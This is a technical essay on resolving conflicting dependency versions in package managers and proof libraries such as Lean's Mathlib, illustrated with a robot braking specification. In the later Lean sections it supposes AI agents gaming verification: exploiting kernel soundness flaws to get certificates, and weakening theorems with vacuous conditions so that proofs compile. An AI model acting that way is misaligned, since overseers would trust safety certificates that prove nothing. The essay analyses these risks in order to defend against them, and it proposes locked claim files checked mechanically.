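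Dart's documentation gives an example that contains a diamond. A program needs version 2 of a package called target and any version of another called foo. The newest foo depends on two packages, left and right. Left accepts version 1.0.0 or later of a package called shared, and right accepts only versions before 2.0.0. Either requirement alone would cause no conflict, but together they force shared 1.0.0, which needs version 1 of target. After three dead ends, PubGrub derives that the newest foo cannot be used with target 2 and selects an older foo.

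PubGrub stores every derived incompatibility with its two causes, so the record of a failed search is a proof that no resolution exists, and the program can print that proof in words. For the robot, it would read roughly: "Because Speed 1 depends on Braking 1 and Scanner 1 depends on Braking 2, Speed 1 is incompatible with Scanner 1. And because Robot 1 depends on both, version solving has failed." The documentation for the Rust version of PubGrub contrasts this with traditional SAT solvers, which are fast but do not explain a failure in terms a user can follow.

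### Allowing only lower bounds

The Go programming language avoids the search by letting each module state only a minimum version for each dependency, not a maximum. Russ Cox described the method in *Minimal Version Selection* (2018), on the blog research!rsc. The algorithm follows all the requirements, lists every version it reaches, and selects the newest listed version of each module. In Cox's example, module A requires B 1.2 and C 1.2, B 1.2 requires D 1.3, and C 1.2 requires D 1.4. The build uses D 1.4, and keeps using it after the maintainers publish D 1.5, until some module in the build requires the new release.

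The running time grows linearly with the number of packages and requirements, and an answer always exists. Cox traces both properties to the form of the constraints. A requirement can state only that one package needs another, not that it excludes another. Such constraints have a unique smallest solution, so two people who start from the same files get the same versions. If any module could declare "not with D 1.3", choosing versions would again require an NP-complete search. Go therefore accepts exclusions only from the top-level module, the only module certain to be in the build.

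Cox also had a practical reason for denying authors more control, which was that their restrictions can force a program to use an old release. Suppose that B accepts only even-numbered releases of D, C accepts only prime-numbered ones, and D has reached 1.99. Each module works alone with a recent release, but a program that uses both gets D 1.2, the only release both accept. In a real case, the Go client for Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of programs across many machines, required a specific two-year-old version of a library for reading YAML files. A developer who used the client could not get a newer version of the library, even after asking for the latest.

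*Software Engineering at Google* considers the method an improvement because an author who requires version 1.7 or later almost certainly had 1.7 installed, so at least one person has run the two together, though it says its authors have not found a good way to measure the benefit. This evidence also covers only the author who set the highest minimum. In Cox's example, B's author developed against D 1.3, but the build uses D 1.4. In such cases, Go relies on a promise that newer releases work as well as older ones. Maintainers who break that promise must publish the release under a new major version, which Go treats as a different package.

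That promise creates a problem for theories, because a maintainer can strengthen an axiom and still call the release compatible. The algorithm keeps the newest version on the list, so it selects the strongest assumptions that any author required. If Braking 1.1 guarantees b ≥ 2 and Braking 1.2 guarantees b ≥ 4, one module that requires 1.2 makes the scanner module assume b ≥ 4 as well, without breaking any proof.

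### Letting one version win without asking

Other tools resolve conflicting requirements by a fixed rule, a practice known as mediation, instead of looking for a version that everyone accepts. Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* explains that Maven, a build tool for Java, uses the "nearest definition", the version with the shortest path to the top-level project. If A uses B, B uses C and C uses D 2.0, while A also uses E and E uses D 1.0, then Maven uses D 1.0 throughout. When two paths have the same length, Maven uses the version that comes first in the file. Gradle, another build tool used mainly for Java, selects the highest version requested. NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET platform, selects the lowest version that meets the stated minimums.

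Maven's developers ran into the problem in their own project. According to a ticket in Apache's issue tracker, one part of Maven required a newer version of a library called wagon, but the core program got an older version because another component depended on that version.

Under Maven's rule, the robot's value of b would depend on whether the speed or scanner module is listed first, because the two are equally close to the top.

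| Rule | Version of Braking | Result at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solver | None | An error that reports the conflict |
| Nearest, speed module listed first | 1 | "No contact" is provable |
| Nearest, scanner module listed first | 2 | The speed theorem fails if someone rechecks it |
| Highest requested | 2 | The speed theorem fails if someone rechecks it |

The second row is the dangerous one, because rechecking every proof would not help. With b = 4 throughout, the argument is valid. The conflict has disappeared, along with the only evidence that one team had measured a deceleration of 2 m/s². The last two rows are safer only because the newer version happens to contain the lower deceleration. If it had contained the higher one, the highest-version rule would have produced the false proof. Even in those rows, a tool that stored theorems without rerunning their proofs would use the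 0.5 m result under a theory that contradicts it.

Silent mediation is therefore the worst of these rules for a safety claim, because a module can end up resting on a theory that its authors never checked. Some software developers take a similar view. Gradle lets an author declare a version "strictly", so that resolution fails if there is a request for a higher version elsewhere. MicroEJ's *Manage Resolution Conflicts* describes a plugin for embedded software that adds rules for when Gradle must stop, to make resolution safer than the default.

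### Choosing for everyone in advance

An organisation can also settle the versions in advance. Google keeps most of its code in a single repository that roughly 50,000 engineers share. Its One-Version Rule, described in *Software Engineering at Google*, is that developers must never have a choice about which version of a component to depend on. Google's *The One Version Rule* justifies the policy partly by noting that when one team upgrades a shared library, the resulting diamond conflict may take another team that did nothing wrong days or weeks to repair.

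Under the rule, teams deal with incompatibilities when a package is upgraded. Google expects a maintainer to be able to upgrade an outside package with 30 days' notice, and teams whose projects break are responsible for fixing them. A team can keep two versions for up to a month by filing a request. A longer exception needs a migration plan and a director's approval, and permanent exceptions are rare. Google once let engineers store packages in directories named after versions, but stopped for most languages because people took the directories as permission to keep several versions.

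Google's Fuchsia operating system has the same rule for source code but exempts precompiled components. A specification would need to be stricter about theorems that arrive without their proofs, which are its equivalent of precompiled components. The speed module's 0.5 m result is such a theorem, and it could still be present in a repository whose only braking theory was Braking 2.

Public collections work in a similar way. A Debian suite, such as the current stable release, normally has one version of each package, and Stackage offers a compatible set of Haskell libraries. The curators choose most of the versions, and the resolver mainly checks that they are compatible. This works for users who can get everything from one collection, but two modules built on different collections can still form a diamond, and no curator has authority over both.

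opam, the package manager for the OCaml language, gathers evidence about each new release instead of relying on its number. Almost any change to an OCaml library can break a program that uses it, because one module can include the whole contents of another. Go's method would therefore not work there, as Gibb and colleagues explain. By default, opam packages set no upper limit on the versions they accept. When a maintainer proposes a new release, an automated system builds and tests every package that depends on it. If a package fails, the repository's maintainers add an upper limit to that package's requirements, so that resolvers won't combine it with the new release.

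This practice would suit theories well, since rechecking a proof is a more exact test than running a program on a few inputs. If the maintainers of Braking proposed changing b from 4 to 2, the system would recheck the speed module, find that the 0.5 m theorem fails, and record that the module needs a version before 2. A resolver could then report the conflict before anyone assembled a robot. But a release that only strengthened an axiom would pass for every module, so the owners would still have to confirm the new figure for their own robots. Computing power also limits the method. *Software Engineering at Google* warns that testing a change against every past combination of versions would take an enormous amount of it, even for Google.

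### Refusal and its costs

Apart from tests like opam's, all these rules compare version labels, which carry little information about what a theory means. *Software Engineering at Google* describes a version number as the maintainer's estimate of how risky a release is, which a solver then treats as fact. Version ranges are also guesses. In *Minimal Version Selection Revisited*, matklad (2024) points out that a library author who lists "1.2.3" as a dependency is accepting a set of versions, some of which may not exist yet, and that the final application determines which one the library gets. For a program, it is reasonable to trust the maintainers to be careful, but the author of a safety module who accepts "Braking 1 or later" is accepting axioms that nobody has written yet. It would be better to list only the versions against which someone has checked the module's proofs and confirmed its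 assumptions.

Narrower lists would make the resolver refuse more often, and for a specification, a refusal with an explanation is the most useful result it can give. An explanation like PubGrub's shows which modules conflict and how each one depends on Braking. It does not show what the conflict is about, because the resolver does not examine the axioms. An interpolant such as "b > 3" does show this, and the engineer can then ask the two teams about their brake tests.

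Critics can fairly reply that refusal stops work, often for no good reason. *Software Engineering at Google* says that much of the effort spent on version conflicts is wasted, because the rejected combination would have worked. An engineer with a deadline may also be tempted to change "Braking 1" to "any version" in the speed module's requirements, so that the resolver accepts a combination nobody has checked. This is as unsafe as Maven's silent choice and harder to notice, since the module now appears to support both versions.

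These are reasons to make refusals easier to resolve, and proofs can help. A tool could widen a module's version range only after it had rechecked the module's proofs against each added version and the module's owner had confirmed the new axioms. If the engineer still needs to override a module's requirements, Go's treatment of exclusions is a good model. The override would go in the top-level specification and apply only to that robot, and the speed and scanner modules would keep their original requirements.

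## Keeping a proof library on one version

Users of proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal proofs and checking them step by step, mostly agree to use one current version of each large library. Projects built on a library have to adapt when it changes. This policy is easier to defend for proof libraries than for ordinary software, because a proof assistant can recheck every theorem after a change. But it requires constant upkeep, and a repair that passes the checker may change what a theorem claims.

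### Why libraries agree

Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, loads everything a file imports into a single environment, which holds one definition for each name. If two imported packages both define a number called Braking.b, Lean stops with an error. Renaming one copy removes the error but leaves two separate versions of the same concept, as a second copy of Bool would in Clear. With two copies of the real numbers, a number from one could not be added directly to a number from the other.

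The connections are also too numerous to manage by hand. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in the February 2026 version of Lean's main mathematical library, with 8.4 million dependencies among them. Lean itself adds 74.2% of those dependencies, and they don't appear in the source text. For example, when an author writes a + 0 = a, Lean inserts references to the theory behind the plus sign. A project that mixed two versions of Mathlib could therefore fail because of dependencies its author never wrote.

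Lake, Lean's package manager, chooses one version of each package. Li (2025), in *How does lake handle transitive dependencies?*, asked what happens when a project requires version 1 of a package and one of the project's dependencies requires version 2. Kim Morrison and Mac Malone, two of Lean's developers, answered that Lake first settles the packages the top-level project lists. It then works through those packages' dependencies in depth and ignores any later request for a package it has already chosen, even if the request names a different version. Morrison said this was not good enough, and Malone said they had not documented the rule publicly because they expected to change it.

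For the warehouse robot, this rule has the same weakness as Maven's, because the value of b depends on which module the project lists first. The engineer can avoid this by listing Braking in the top-level project, where it overrides both modules and a reviewer can find it.

Lake has gained features since then, but the announcements do not replace this rule. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025), a project can now request a range of versions, and Lake picks the newest one in that range. Lake makes this choice within a single request and does not search for a version that satisfies several packages. In January 2026, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), also listed experimental support for several versions of a package in one dependency tree in *The State of Lean*. Lake's developers had already added a related procedure, which the Lean Language Reference describes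 as a way to distinguish modules that more than one package defines. These are steps towards isolation, but the September 2026 to February 2027 roadmap from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, has no item on choosing versions. An engineer should therefore still expect a single version and should state it explicitly.

### The upkeep

Mathlib changes constantly. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how its maintainers limit disruption to projects that depend on it. Most of the adjustments these projects need are simple, and the most common is updating the name of a theorem. When maintainers rename a theorem, they keep the old name for several months with a marker that gives the new one, so old proofs still compile but produce a warning. Renamed files are harder to handle because Lean reads the list of imports before it can issue that kind of warning,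 so the maintainers leave a file under the old name that points to the new location.

They also try to keep fragile proofs out of the library. Every contribution needs a code review, and programs called linters check it for known problems. At the time of the paper, Mathlib defined 26 linters that check each command as an author writes it, and its dependencies supplied 10 more. One linter flags a flexible proof step followed by a rigid one. A flexible step simplifies a formula with whatever lemmas are available, while a rigid step works only if the formula has an exact form. If someone later adds a lemma that simplifies the formula further, the rigid step fails even though nobody has changed the proof. Another linter flags a section of a file that has no end marker, because moving code between files can extend that section's assumptions to later theorems and change their meaning.

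The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of about 4.8 million lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, accepts separate articles by many authors, reviews them and keeps them working as Isabelle changes. Isabelle's linters apply only to new submissions. Isabelle's developers can test a change to the system or to a theory against the projects that depend on it, much as opam tests OCaml packages. Lean had no such tool when Baanen and colleagues wrote, and Lean FRO still lists it as work in progress. The Rocq Platform, for the proof assistant formerly called Coq, distributes a set of packages that work together, as Stackage does for Haskell.

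Baanen and colleagues note that Luan and colleagues have classified the compatibility problems in the Isabelle archive. The examples below show some of the variety of such problems in Lean. They come from the lists of breaking changes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on an existing project |
|---|---|---|
| New name | The lemma if_pos becomes ite_eq_left | The old name works, with a warning |
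| Removed argument | A function loses an input it never used | Compilation fails until the author deletes it |
| Changed type | Comparing two decimal numbers with Float.lt returns a computed true or false instead of a proposition | Proofs about the comparison may fail |
| Less automatic unfolding | Lean expands the definition of String.toList in fewer situations | Some proofs need an extra step |
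| New meaning | The numeric codes for input and output errors follow a different standard | Code that tests for an old number can still compile |

Lean's maintainers can make the first change less disruptive with an alias, and the next three usually cause an error. The last matters most for a specification, because a successful build does not rule it out. De Moura expected 2026 to be the last year with significant changes to Lean and its standard library, but that expectation does not cover theories such as Braking.

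### Lean Pool: upgrades by AI agents

The fullest public record of what an upgrade breaks comes from an archive that AI agents maintain. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes this collection of finished formal proofs, which all use the same version of Lean and the same version of Mathlib. On 21 September 2026 the archive held 211 projects totaling 3.2 million lines, compared with 2.3 million in Mathlib. AI wrote the proofs in 102 projects, people wrote them in 70, and the rest were mixed. AI also wrote all but one page of the paper and computed its figures from the archive's source history and logs.

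An upgrade has four steps:

1. A scheduled job detects a new release and prepares an environment with it.
2. The job compiles every project in that environment without changing its source.
3. It assigns each project that fails to a repair agent.
4. It combines the agents' patches, builds the whole archive and opens a draft change, which the maintainers accept or reject.

The table shows how many projects failed in the second step of each upgrade. The label "rc" means release candidate, a trial version that developers publish before the final one.

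| From Lean | To Lean | Projects that failed | Share | Lines changed in the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 | 4.31.0-rc1 | 44 of 59 | 75% | 25,583 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 4.32.0-rc1 | 58 of 91 | 64% | 5,653 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 4.33.0-rc1 | 100 of 143 | 70% | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 4.33.0-rc2 | 19 of 145 | 13% | 5,221 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 4.34.0-rc1 | 3 of 148 | 2% | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 4.34.0 | 97 of 191 | 51% | 5,951 |

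The first five counts come from replays, in which Ilin took the source from just before each upgrade and compiled it in the new environment. The last comes from the log of the upgrade itself. In that upgrade, another 32 projects compiled with warnings, which left 62 that needed no attention. Agents started 97 repair jobs, and 95 succeeded. The two failures concerned the fundamental groups of graphs and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. A successful job did not guarantee that its patch would work with the others, and agents had to do more work before the combined archive passed its checks.

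Version labels are a poor guide to how many projects an upgrade will break. The step to 4.34.0-rc1 began a new minor release and broke 3 projects, while the step from that trial version to the final 4.34.0 broke 97. Mathlib can change along with Lean, so the failures may not all be due to Lean, but an engineer who planned the work from Lean's version numbers would have expected the opposite result. The amount of imported material a project uses is a poor guide too, because a single broken reference is enough to make the project fail. Li, Peng and colleagues found that Mathlib's files use a median of only 1.6% of the declarations they import, yet half or more of the Lean Pool projects failed in four of the six upgrades.

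The number of broken projects doesn't measure repair work, because a project with one renamed lemma counts as much as a project whose main proof no longer works. The number of lines changed isn't a good measure either, because agents also clean up code that already compiles. They edited 448 files in the upgrade that broke only 3 projects. Ilin has no record of how much money or human time the upgrades took. A complete build of the archive took about an hour on a machine with 16 processors, so a team could reasonably recheck a specification of that size after every change to a shared theory.

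Lean Pool's success with repairs is weaker evidence that repairs would work for a theory like Braking. The archive rejects projects that add axioms to Lean's standard three, so its repair agents normally look for a new proof of a mathematical fact that is still true. After the maintainers of Braking change b from 4 to 2, the claim that the robot stops from 2 m/s within 0.5 m is false. An agent can make the module compile only by changing or removing that claim.

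### Two routes to one structure

Diamonds can remain even when every module uses the same version. Lean organises much of mathematics with type classes, which are lists of operations and the laws they satisfy. An additive monoid, for example, has an associative addition and a zero. A declaration called an instance supplies the operations for a particular kind of number, and other instances derive one structure from another. Lean searches these instances automatically. If two chains of instances lead to the same structure, different theorems may use different chains, and both chains have to supply matching operations.

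Suppose that n is a natural number and x is an integer, and consider the product n·x. Lean could obtain this operation in two ways:

- From addition: 0·x = 0, and (n + 1)·x = n·x + x. This makes 3·x the result of adding x three times, starting from 0.
- From multiplication: convert n to an integer and multiply it by x.

The two definitions always give the same value, and for 3 and 5 Lean can calculate 15 with either one. But for a variable n, proving that they agree requires induction. When Lean compares two expressions automatically, it only unfolds their definitions, a test called definitional equality. The first definition counts down from n, so Lean cannot unfold it fully without a specific number. A lemma about the first product would then fail to apply to a formula that uses the second, although both are displayed as n·x.

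The remedy is forgetful inheritance. The library's definition of an additive monoid includes the product n·x and the two laws in the first bullet point. Whoever declares that the integers form an additive monoid fills in ordinary multiplication and proves the two laws once. Lean then gets the product from the additive monoid by taking the stored operation and forgetting the rest, without constructing anything, so both routes end in integer multiplication. The drawback is a longer definition, with more for each new instance to supply or accept by default.

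Authors can also keep operations and laws in separate classes. Mathlib once had a single class for ordered commutative monoids, which combined a commutative monoid, an order and the laws that connect them. Baanen and colleagues describe its replacement, which keeps the monoid and the order separate and puts the connecting laws in a third class. They made the change mainly for speed, since Lean had been searching the ordered structures whenever it needed an ordinary monoid. The change also leaves fewer paths through which a type can get the same operation.

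A robot model could contain a similar diamond. One module might define stopping distance as average speed times stopping time, (v/2)·(v/b), and another as v²/(2b). These are equal, but the engineer may have to give Lean a short proof of that before using a theorem about one in an argument about the other. This mismatch is less dangerous than the one between the two versions of Braking, because it leaves the engineer with a missing proof rather than a false one.

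Whether two routes match can depend on the version of Lean. *Lean 4.31.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports a large effort to control how far Lean unfolds definitions when it compares them. Version 4.33 tightened the default again, which the Lean Language Reference calls the change most likely to need attention when moving a project. The usual symptom is that an automatic proof step stops using a lemma because it no longer recognises two types as equal. An author can restore the old behaviour with an option, but a lasting repair requires finding out why the types differ. This change may explain some of the 100 failures in the move to 4.33.0-rc1, but Ilin does not sort the failures by cause.

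### Why not stay on an old version?

A team could avoid most of this work by pinning Lean and all its libraries to the versions it started with. The proofs would still compile, but Lean's kernel, the program of about 8,000 lines of C++ that makes the final check on every proof, might turn out to have a soundness bug. Such a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and that statement could be "no contact".

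Several such bugs became known in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types, according to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

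That bug was more serious because it also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator runs a submitted proof in isolation and verifies that it proves exactly the stated claim from permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have this bug. However, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Version 4.33, released on 10 August, includes these fixes and fixes for three more soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator.

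Version 4.34, released in September, fixed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. In one, the result when the kernel checked whether two expressions were equal could depend on its earlier checks. In another, the kernel accepted an expression it should have rejected, and nanoda also accepted the resulting proof. The third required a counter to overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

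An error outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The security company traced the problem to a function that extracts pieces of text and found that it affected every stable version through 4.33.1. The Lean Language Reference lists a fix in 4.34 for a mismatch between the function's logical description and the code that runs.

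Exploiting the three bugs fixed in 4.34 requires a deliberately constructed input, so a team that compiles only its own proofs faces little risk from them. The risk is greater under plans such as ARIA's, in which AI agents would write many of the proofs. An agent under pressure to produce a certificate might find a flaw in the checker before it finds a valid proof. A team that checks untrusted proofs therefore cannot stay on a kernel version with known soundness bugs.

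A team can, however, update the kernel without updating the theories. Lean can export a proof in a low-level form that other checkers read, and an exported proof no longer depends on the automatic steps that upgrades tend to break. If the checkers support the export format, a team can keep Braking and Mathlib at their current versions and recheck the exported proofs with current kernels. Otherwise, a team still on 4.31 would have to upgrade its whole project to get the July fixes, and 58 of 91 Lean Pool projects failed at roughly that step. Lean FRO plans to make rechecking routine with a command that runs every kernel shipped with Lean.

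### Repairs that change a theorem

The case against constant upgrading is that repairing a theorem may change its meaning. When Lean Pool moved to 4.34.0, some repairs strengthened the hypotheses of theorems, for example by adding conditions about which sets have a well-defined size, so those theorems now cover fewer cases. This can be reasonable when the underlying library has changed its requirements. But Ilin points out that a successful build does not show that every statement is equivalent to the one it replaced.

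Suppose an agent moves the speed module to Braking 2 and finds that the 0.5 m theorem fails. It could add a condition, changing the theorem to "if b ≥ 4, a robot moving at 2 m/s stops within 0.5 m". The new theorem is correct, because 2²/(2b) is at most 0.5 whenever b is at least 4. But under Braking 2, b is 2, so the condition never holds and the theorem is vacuous. If the agent adds the same condition to "no contact", the whole specification compiles, but the certificate covers no robot that the world model allows.

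A second AI model that reviews the changes might notice this, but Lean Pool's experience does not justify relying on one. Its review service judged whether formal statements matched the results they were meant to express. When the service reviewed a submission twice, the two verdicts agreed in 37 of 69 pairs. The submission or the reviewing model may have changed between the two reviews, so the figure is an imperfect measure of reliability. The maintainers had switched the service off by the time Ilin collected the data.

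A mechanical comparison is more dependable. The engineer can write the safety claim in a file that the repair agents cannot edit, let them change only the proofs, and use comparator to check that the proofs establish that exact claim. A version of the claim with the extra condition b ≥ 4 would then fail the comparison. The locked file must also contain the definitions and axioms that the claim uses, because "stopping distance" is written the same way in both versions of Braking. If the upgrade changes one of those axioms, the comparison should fail until the people who measured the brakes have confirmed the new figure for this robot.

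## Giving each module its own copy

An engineer cannot always move both modules to one version. The speed module's authors may have left, or a regulator may have approved the scanner module exactly as it stands. Isolation gives each module its own copy of the version its authors used, under a separate name. This works well for programs and pure mathematics, but in a theory about the world it can hide a false assumption.

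### Which versions may coexist

Gibb and colleagues extend their Package Calculus to cover package managers that install several versions of a package together. The extension, the Concurrent Package Calculus, replaces version uniqueness with a weaker condition. A granularity function, g, assigns each version to a group, and a resolution may contain two versions of a package only if they belong to different groups. If g puts every version in one group, no two can coexist, and the result is the original calculus. If g(v) = v, each version is its own group and any number can coexist, as in npm and Nix. For Cargo, g(x.y.z) = x, so versions 1.4.0 and 2.0.0 can coexist but 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 cannot.

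The calculus also needs a parent relation, π, which records which package uses which copy. Each pair in π links a package to one that depends on it, and each parent must have exactly one child for each of its dependencies. If g(v) = v, the warehouse robot now has a valid resolution that contains Robot 1, Speed 1, Scanner 1, Braking 1 and Braking 2. Here, π links Braking 1 to Speed 1, Braking 2 to Scanner 1, and both Speed 1 and Scanner 1 to Robot 1.

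A certificate for an isolated specification should include π, because a list of versions may not show which version each module uses. Suppose that Scanner 1 could use either version of Braking, and that a third module, which describes ramps, needed version 2. The resolution would contain both versions whichever one the scanner module used, so only π would show which deceleration the scanner theorem assumes. npm stores the same information as nested folder paths in its lock file, which lists the exact versions it installed.

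Gibb and colleagues show that isolation amounts to renaming. They translate the new calculus back into the original one by moving the group into the package's name, so Braking 1 belongs to the package ⟨Braking, 1⟩ and Braking 2 to ⟨Braking, 2⟩. Version uniqueness then allows both because their names differ. The tag "Braking, version 2" has the same effect in Clear. Maintainers of Homebrew, a package manager for macOS, add versions to package names by hand for about 2% of packages, such as python@3.11.

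When every version can coexist with every other, the resolver never reports a conflict. This is convenient for a programmer, but an engineer assembling a specification loses the error message that would have prompted a question about the brakes.

### How npm, Cargo and Nix separate the copies

| Package manager | Versions that can coexist | What keeps the copies apart |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Any | A folder inside the package that uses the copy |
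| Cargo (Rust) | Those with different major numbers | The version, added to the names of compiled symbols |
| Nix (many languages) | Any | An installation path that contains a cryptographic hash |

Cargo allows multiple copies of a library only if their major versions differ, because two minor releases in one program would create incompatible types for what should be the same thing. Rust's *Dependency Resolution* gives two examples. If one package needs version 0.6 of the rand library and another needs 0.7, Cargo treats them as incompatible and builds both. If one package requires exactly version 0.4.11 of the log library and another requires exactly 0.4.8, resolution fails.

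Cargo groups versions by their labels so, like Go's method, it can impose an axiom that a maintainer strengthened in a minor release. It can also create an unnecessary copy. When one package requires rand 0.7 and another accepts any version from 0.6 upwards, Cargo may build 0.7.3 for the first and 0.8.5 for the second, although 0.7.3 would suit both. An extra copy makes a program larger, but in a specification it creates a second stopping distance, which blocks proofs that a single copy would allow.

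With Nix, each program records the paths of its own libraries, so separate programs never use each other's copies. This does not protect a single running program that loads two copies of a library. *Keeping one version of everything* (Zakaria, 2026) describes such a case in fluent-bit, a program that collects logs. Its developers had copied zstd, a compression library, into their own source, and the program also used a system library that loaded another version of zstd at run time. The two versions arranged the same data differently, and logging corrupted the program's memory. The conflict did not appear in Nix's dependency graph because one zstd was part of fluent-bit's own source, much like an axiom that an author retypes instead of importing.

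Zakaria has since given a version-selection tool for Nix an option to require a single version of any library the user names. When asked for Python 3.10 and PostgreSQL 13, the tool chose Python 3.10.12. When also required to use one version of zstd and one of OpenSSL, it chose the older Python 3.10.4. For FFmpeg 5 and Node.js 16, it found no combination that met the single-version requirement and listed the versions that would have mixed. An engineer could use a similar option to require one version of Braking in a specification while allowing copies of less important theories.

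### When two copies meet

Copies cause trouble when something from one copy reaches code that expects the other. Well-Typed, a Haskell consultancy, described a case from the text editor Yi. Yi used one package to decode text and another to search it. Both packages used ByteString, a type for sequences of bytes, but the first was built with version 0.9.0.1 of the bytestring library and the second with 0.9.0.4. When Yi's code passed decoded text to a search function, the compiler stopped with a type error because it treated the two ByteString types as unrelated. Rebuilding one package with the other's version of bytestring would have fixed Yi but broken everything already built on that package.

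This kind of mismatch usually appears at compile time, but in Rust it can go undetected until run time. A Rust program can store a value whose type is not known at compile time and test the type later. If the value's type comes from version 1.0.0 of a library and the program tests for the type of the same name from version 2.0.0, the test fails even though the program compiled.

In the braking example, isolation gives the specification two stopping distances, dist₁ and dist₂. At 2 m/s, dist₁ is 0.5 m and dist₂ is 1.0 m. The speed theorem limits dist₁, but the scanner theorem's condition uses dist₂, so the theorems can't be combined without a translation between the two distances.

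Both distances are ordinary numbers, so only the separate names prevent the false proof. If the scanner module had a parameter for the robot's stopping distance and the engineer set it to 0.5, a type checker would not report an error.

### Public and private dependencies

Well-Typed also noted that two copies are safe in a program as long as neither package exposes the shared library's types in its interface. This suggests that, in general, a module may have its own copy of a theory that only its proofs use (a private dependency), but modules must share any theory whose symbols appear in their interfaces (a public dependency).

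Rust's developers tried to build this rule into Cargo. Rust's *RFC 1977*, a design proposal, calls a dependency public if the package exports some of its types, most often as the inputs or results of functions. Rust's *public_private_dependencies* (2023), which replaced that proposal, describes how a resolver could have enforced the rule:

1. Mark each dependency as public or private.
2. Group together all packages that public dependencies connect, in either direction.
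3. Reject the resolution if any group contains two versions of one package.
4. Reject it also if one package depends on two groups that contain different versions of the same package.

For the robot, Speed 1 and Scanner 1 both mention stopping distance in their interfaces, so step 2 groups Speed 1 with Braking 1 and Scanner 1 with Braking 2. Robot 1 depends on both groups, so the resolver would reject the specification before anyone tried to join the theorems.

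The 2023 proposal postponed these resolver checks, which had held up the feature for six years. Cargo's resolver was hard to adapt, and the developers had found that changing a dependency from private to public could break other people's packages. The proposal kept a compiler warning for when a private dependency's type appears in a public interface. According to Rust's *EXPORTED PRIVATE DEPENDENCIES*, only the nightly test builds of Rust support it. The feature is one of the Rust project's accepted goals, but Rust's *Stabilize public/private dependencies* names no one to do the work and includes a request for a contributor.

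npm has a different way to state that packages must share something. A peer dependency is a requirement that one package places on the version of another package its parent uses. For example, a library of buttons and menus for React, a framework for web pages, can require its parent to supply a compatible version of React instead of bringing its own. If Speed 1 and Scanner 1 declared Braking 1 and Braking 2 as peer dependencies, Robot 1 would have to choose one version for both. Neither version would satisfy both modules, so resolution would fail, as it should.

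Gibb and colleagues' Peer Package Calculus adds one condition to the concurrent calculus: if the parent has selected a version of the peer package, that version must be one the child accepts. If Robot 1 does not depend on Braking directly, it selects no version, so the condition is met automatically and gives no protection. npm used to work this way, and users can still switch on the older behaviour. It now includes required peers even when the parent does not list them.

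Programmers disagree about whether private copies are worth having. Haskell developers have a working prototype of private dependencies. In *Using different versions of the same dependency like Rust*, a discussion on the Haskell forum, one critic expected copies to make programs larger and solver errors more confusing, and argued that library maintainers should instead support several versions of their dependencies. Another participant favoured copies because, without them, every breaking change forces the whole ecosystem to upgrade together. In *Diamond dependency*, a similar discussion about Julia, one participant had considered letting packages declare "internal" dependencies whose types never reach callers, but thought this would be hard to check.

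The check is easier for a formal theory, because every theorem in an interface has an explicit statement. A program can list the symbols in each statement and report any that come from a supposedly private theory.

### What Lean's imports hide

Lean already makes a check like this for individual files, which it calls modules. Lean's *Visibility* describes a public scope in each file, which other files can access, and a private scope, which is hidden from ordinary imports. A plain import puts the imported file's symbols in the private scope, while "public import" also passes them on to files that import this one. Lean does not allow private information in the public scope. If the speed file imported Braking privately, its proofs could use b, but Lean would reject a public theorem whose statement mentioned b. Rust's compiler only warns in the corresponding case.

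These rules determine only what other files can see. Lake still chooses one version of each package for the whole project, and a private import uses that version.

Private scopes can also make a false assumption harder to find. By default, Lean shows other files the name and type of a public definition but not its content, so in a later file b could be visible as a number while its value, 4, is hidden. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but the list would not include b = 4 if Braking made it a definition instead of stating it as an axiom. Claims about the robot are therefore better written as axioms or, better still, as conditions in the theorem itself.

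### Isolation in a proof assistant

One way to isolate a theory in a proof assistant is to rename every definition and theorem in one copy and rebuild the modules that use it. This is easy for Braking, which has only a few symbols. It becomes impractical if the two versions of Braking also depend on different versions of Mathlib, because even the real numbers would then need separate copies.

Hurd, in *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library*, calls this the duplicate theory problem. Suppose someone wants to move a theory of complex numbers from HOL Light, one proof assistant, to HOL4, another that uses the same logic. Exporting it with everything it depends on would bring in HOL Light's real numbers, but HOL4 already has its own. The complex numbers would then use one copy of the reals and HOL4's probability theory the other, so nobody could easily combine the two. Hurd's solution has two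 steps:

1. Export the complex numbers without the real numbers. References to the reals become symbols with no fixed meaning, and the facts about them that the proofs need become assumptions.
2. Import the result into HOL4, match the symbols to HOL4's own real numbers, and use HOL4's theorems to discharge the assumptions.

The names in the two systems may differ, and HOL4 may have more theorems about the reals than the import needs. But the import fails if HOL4 cannot prove one of the assumptions.

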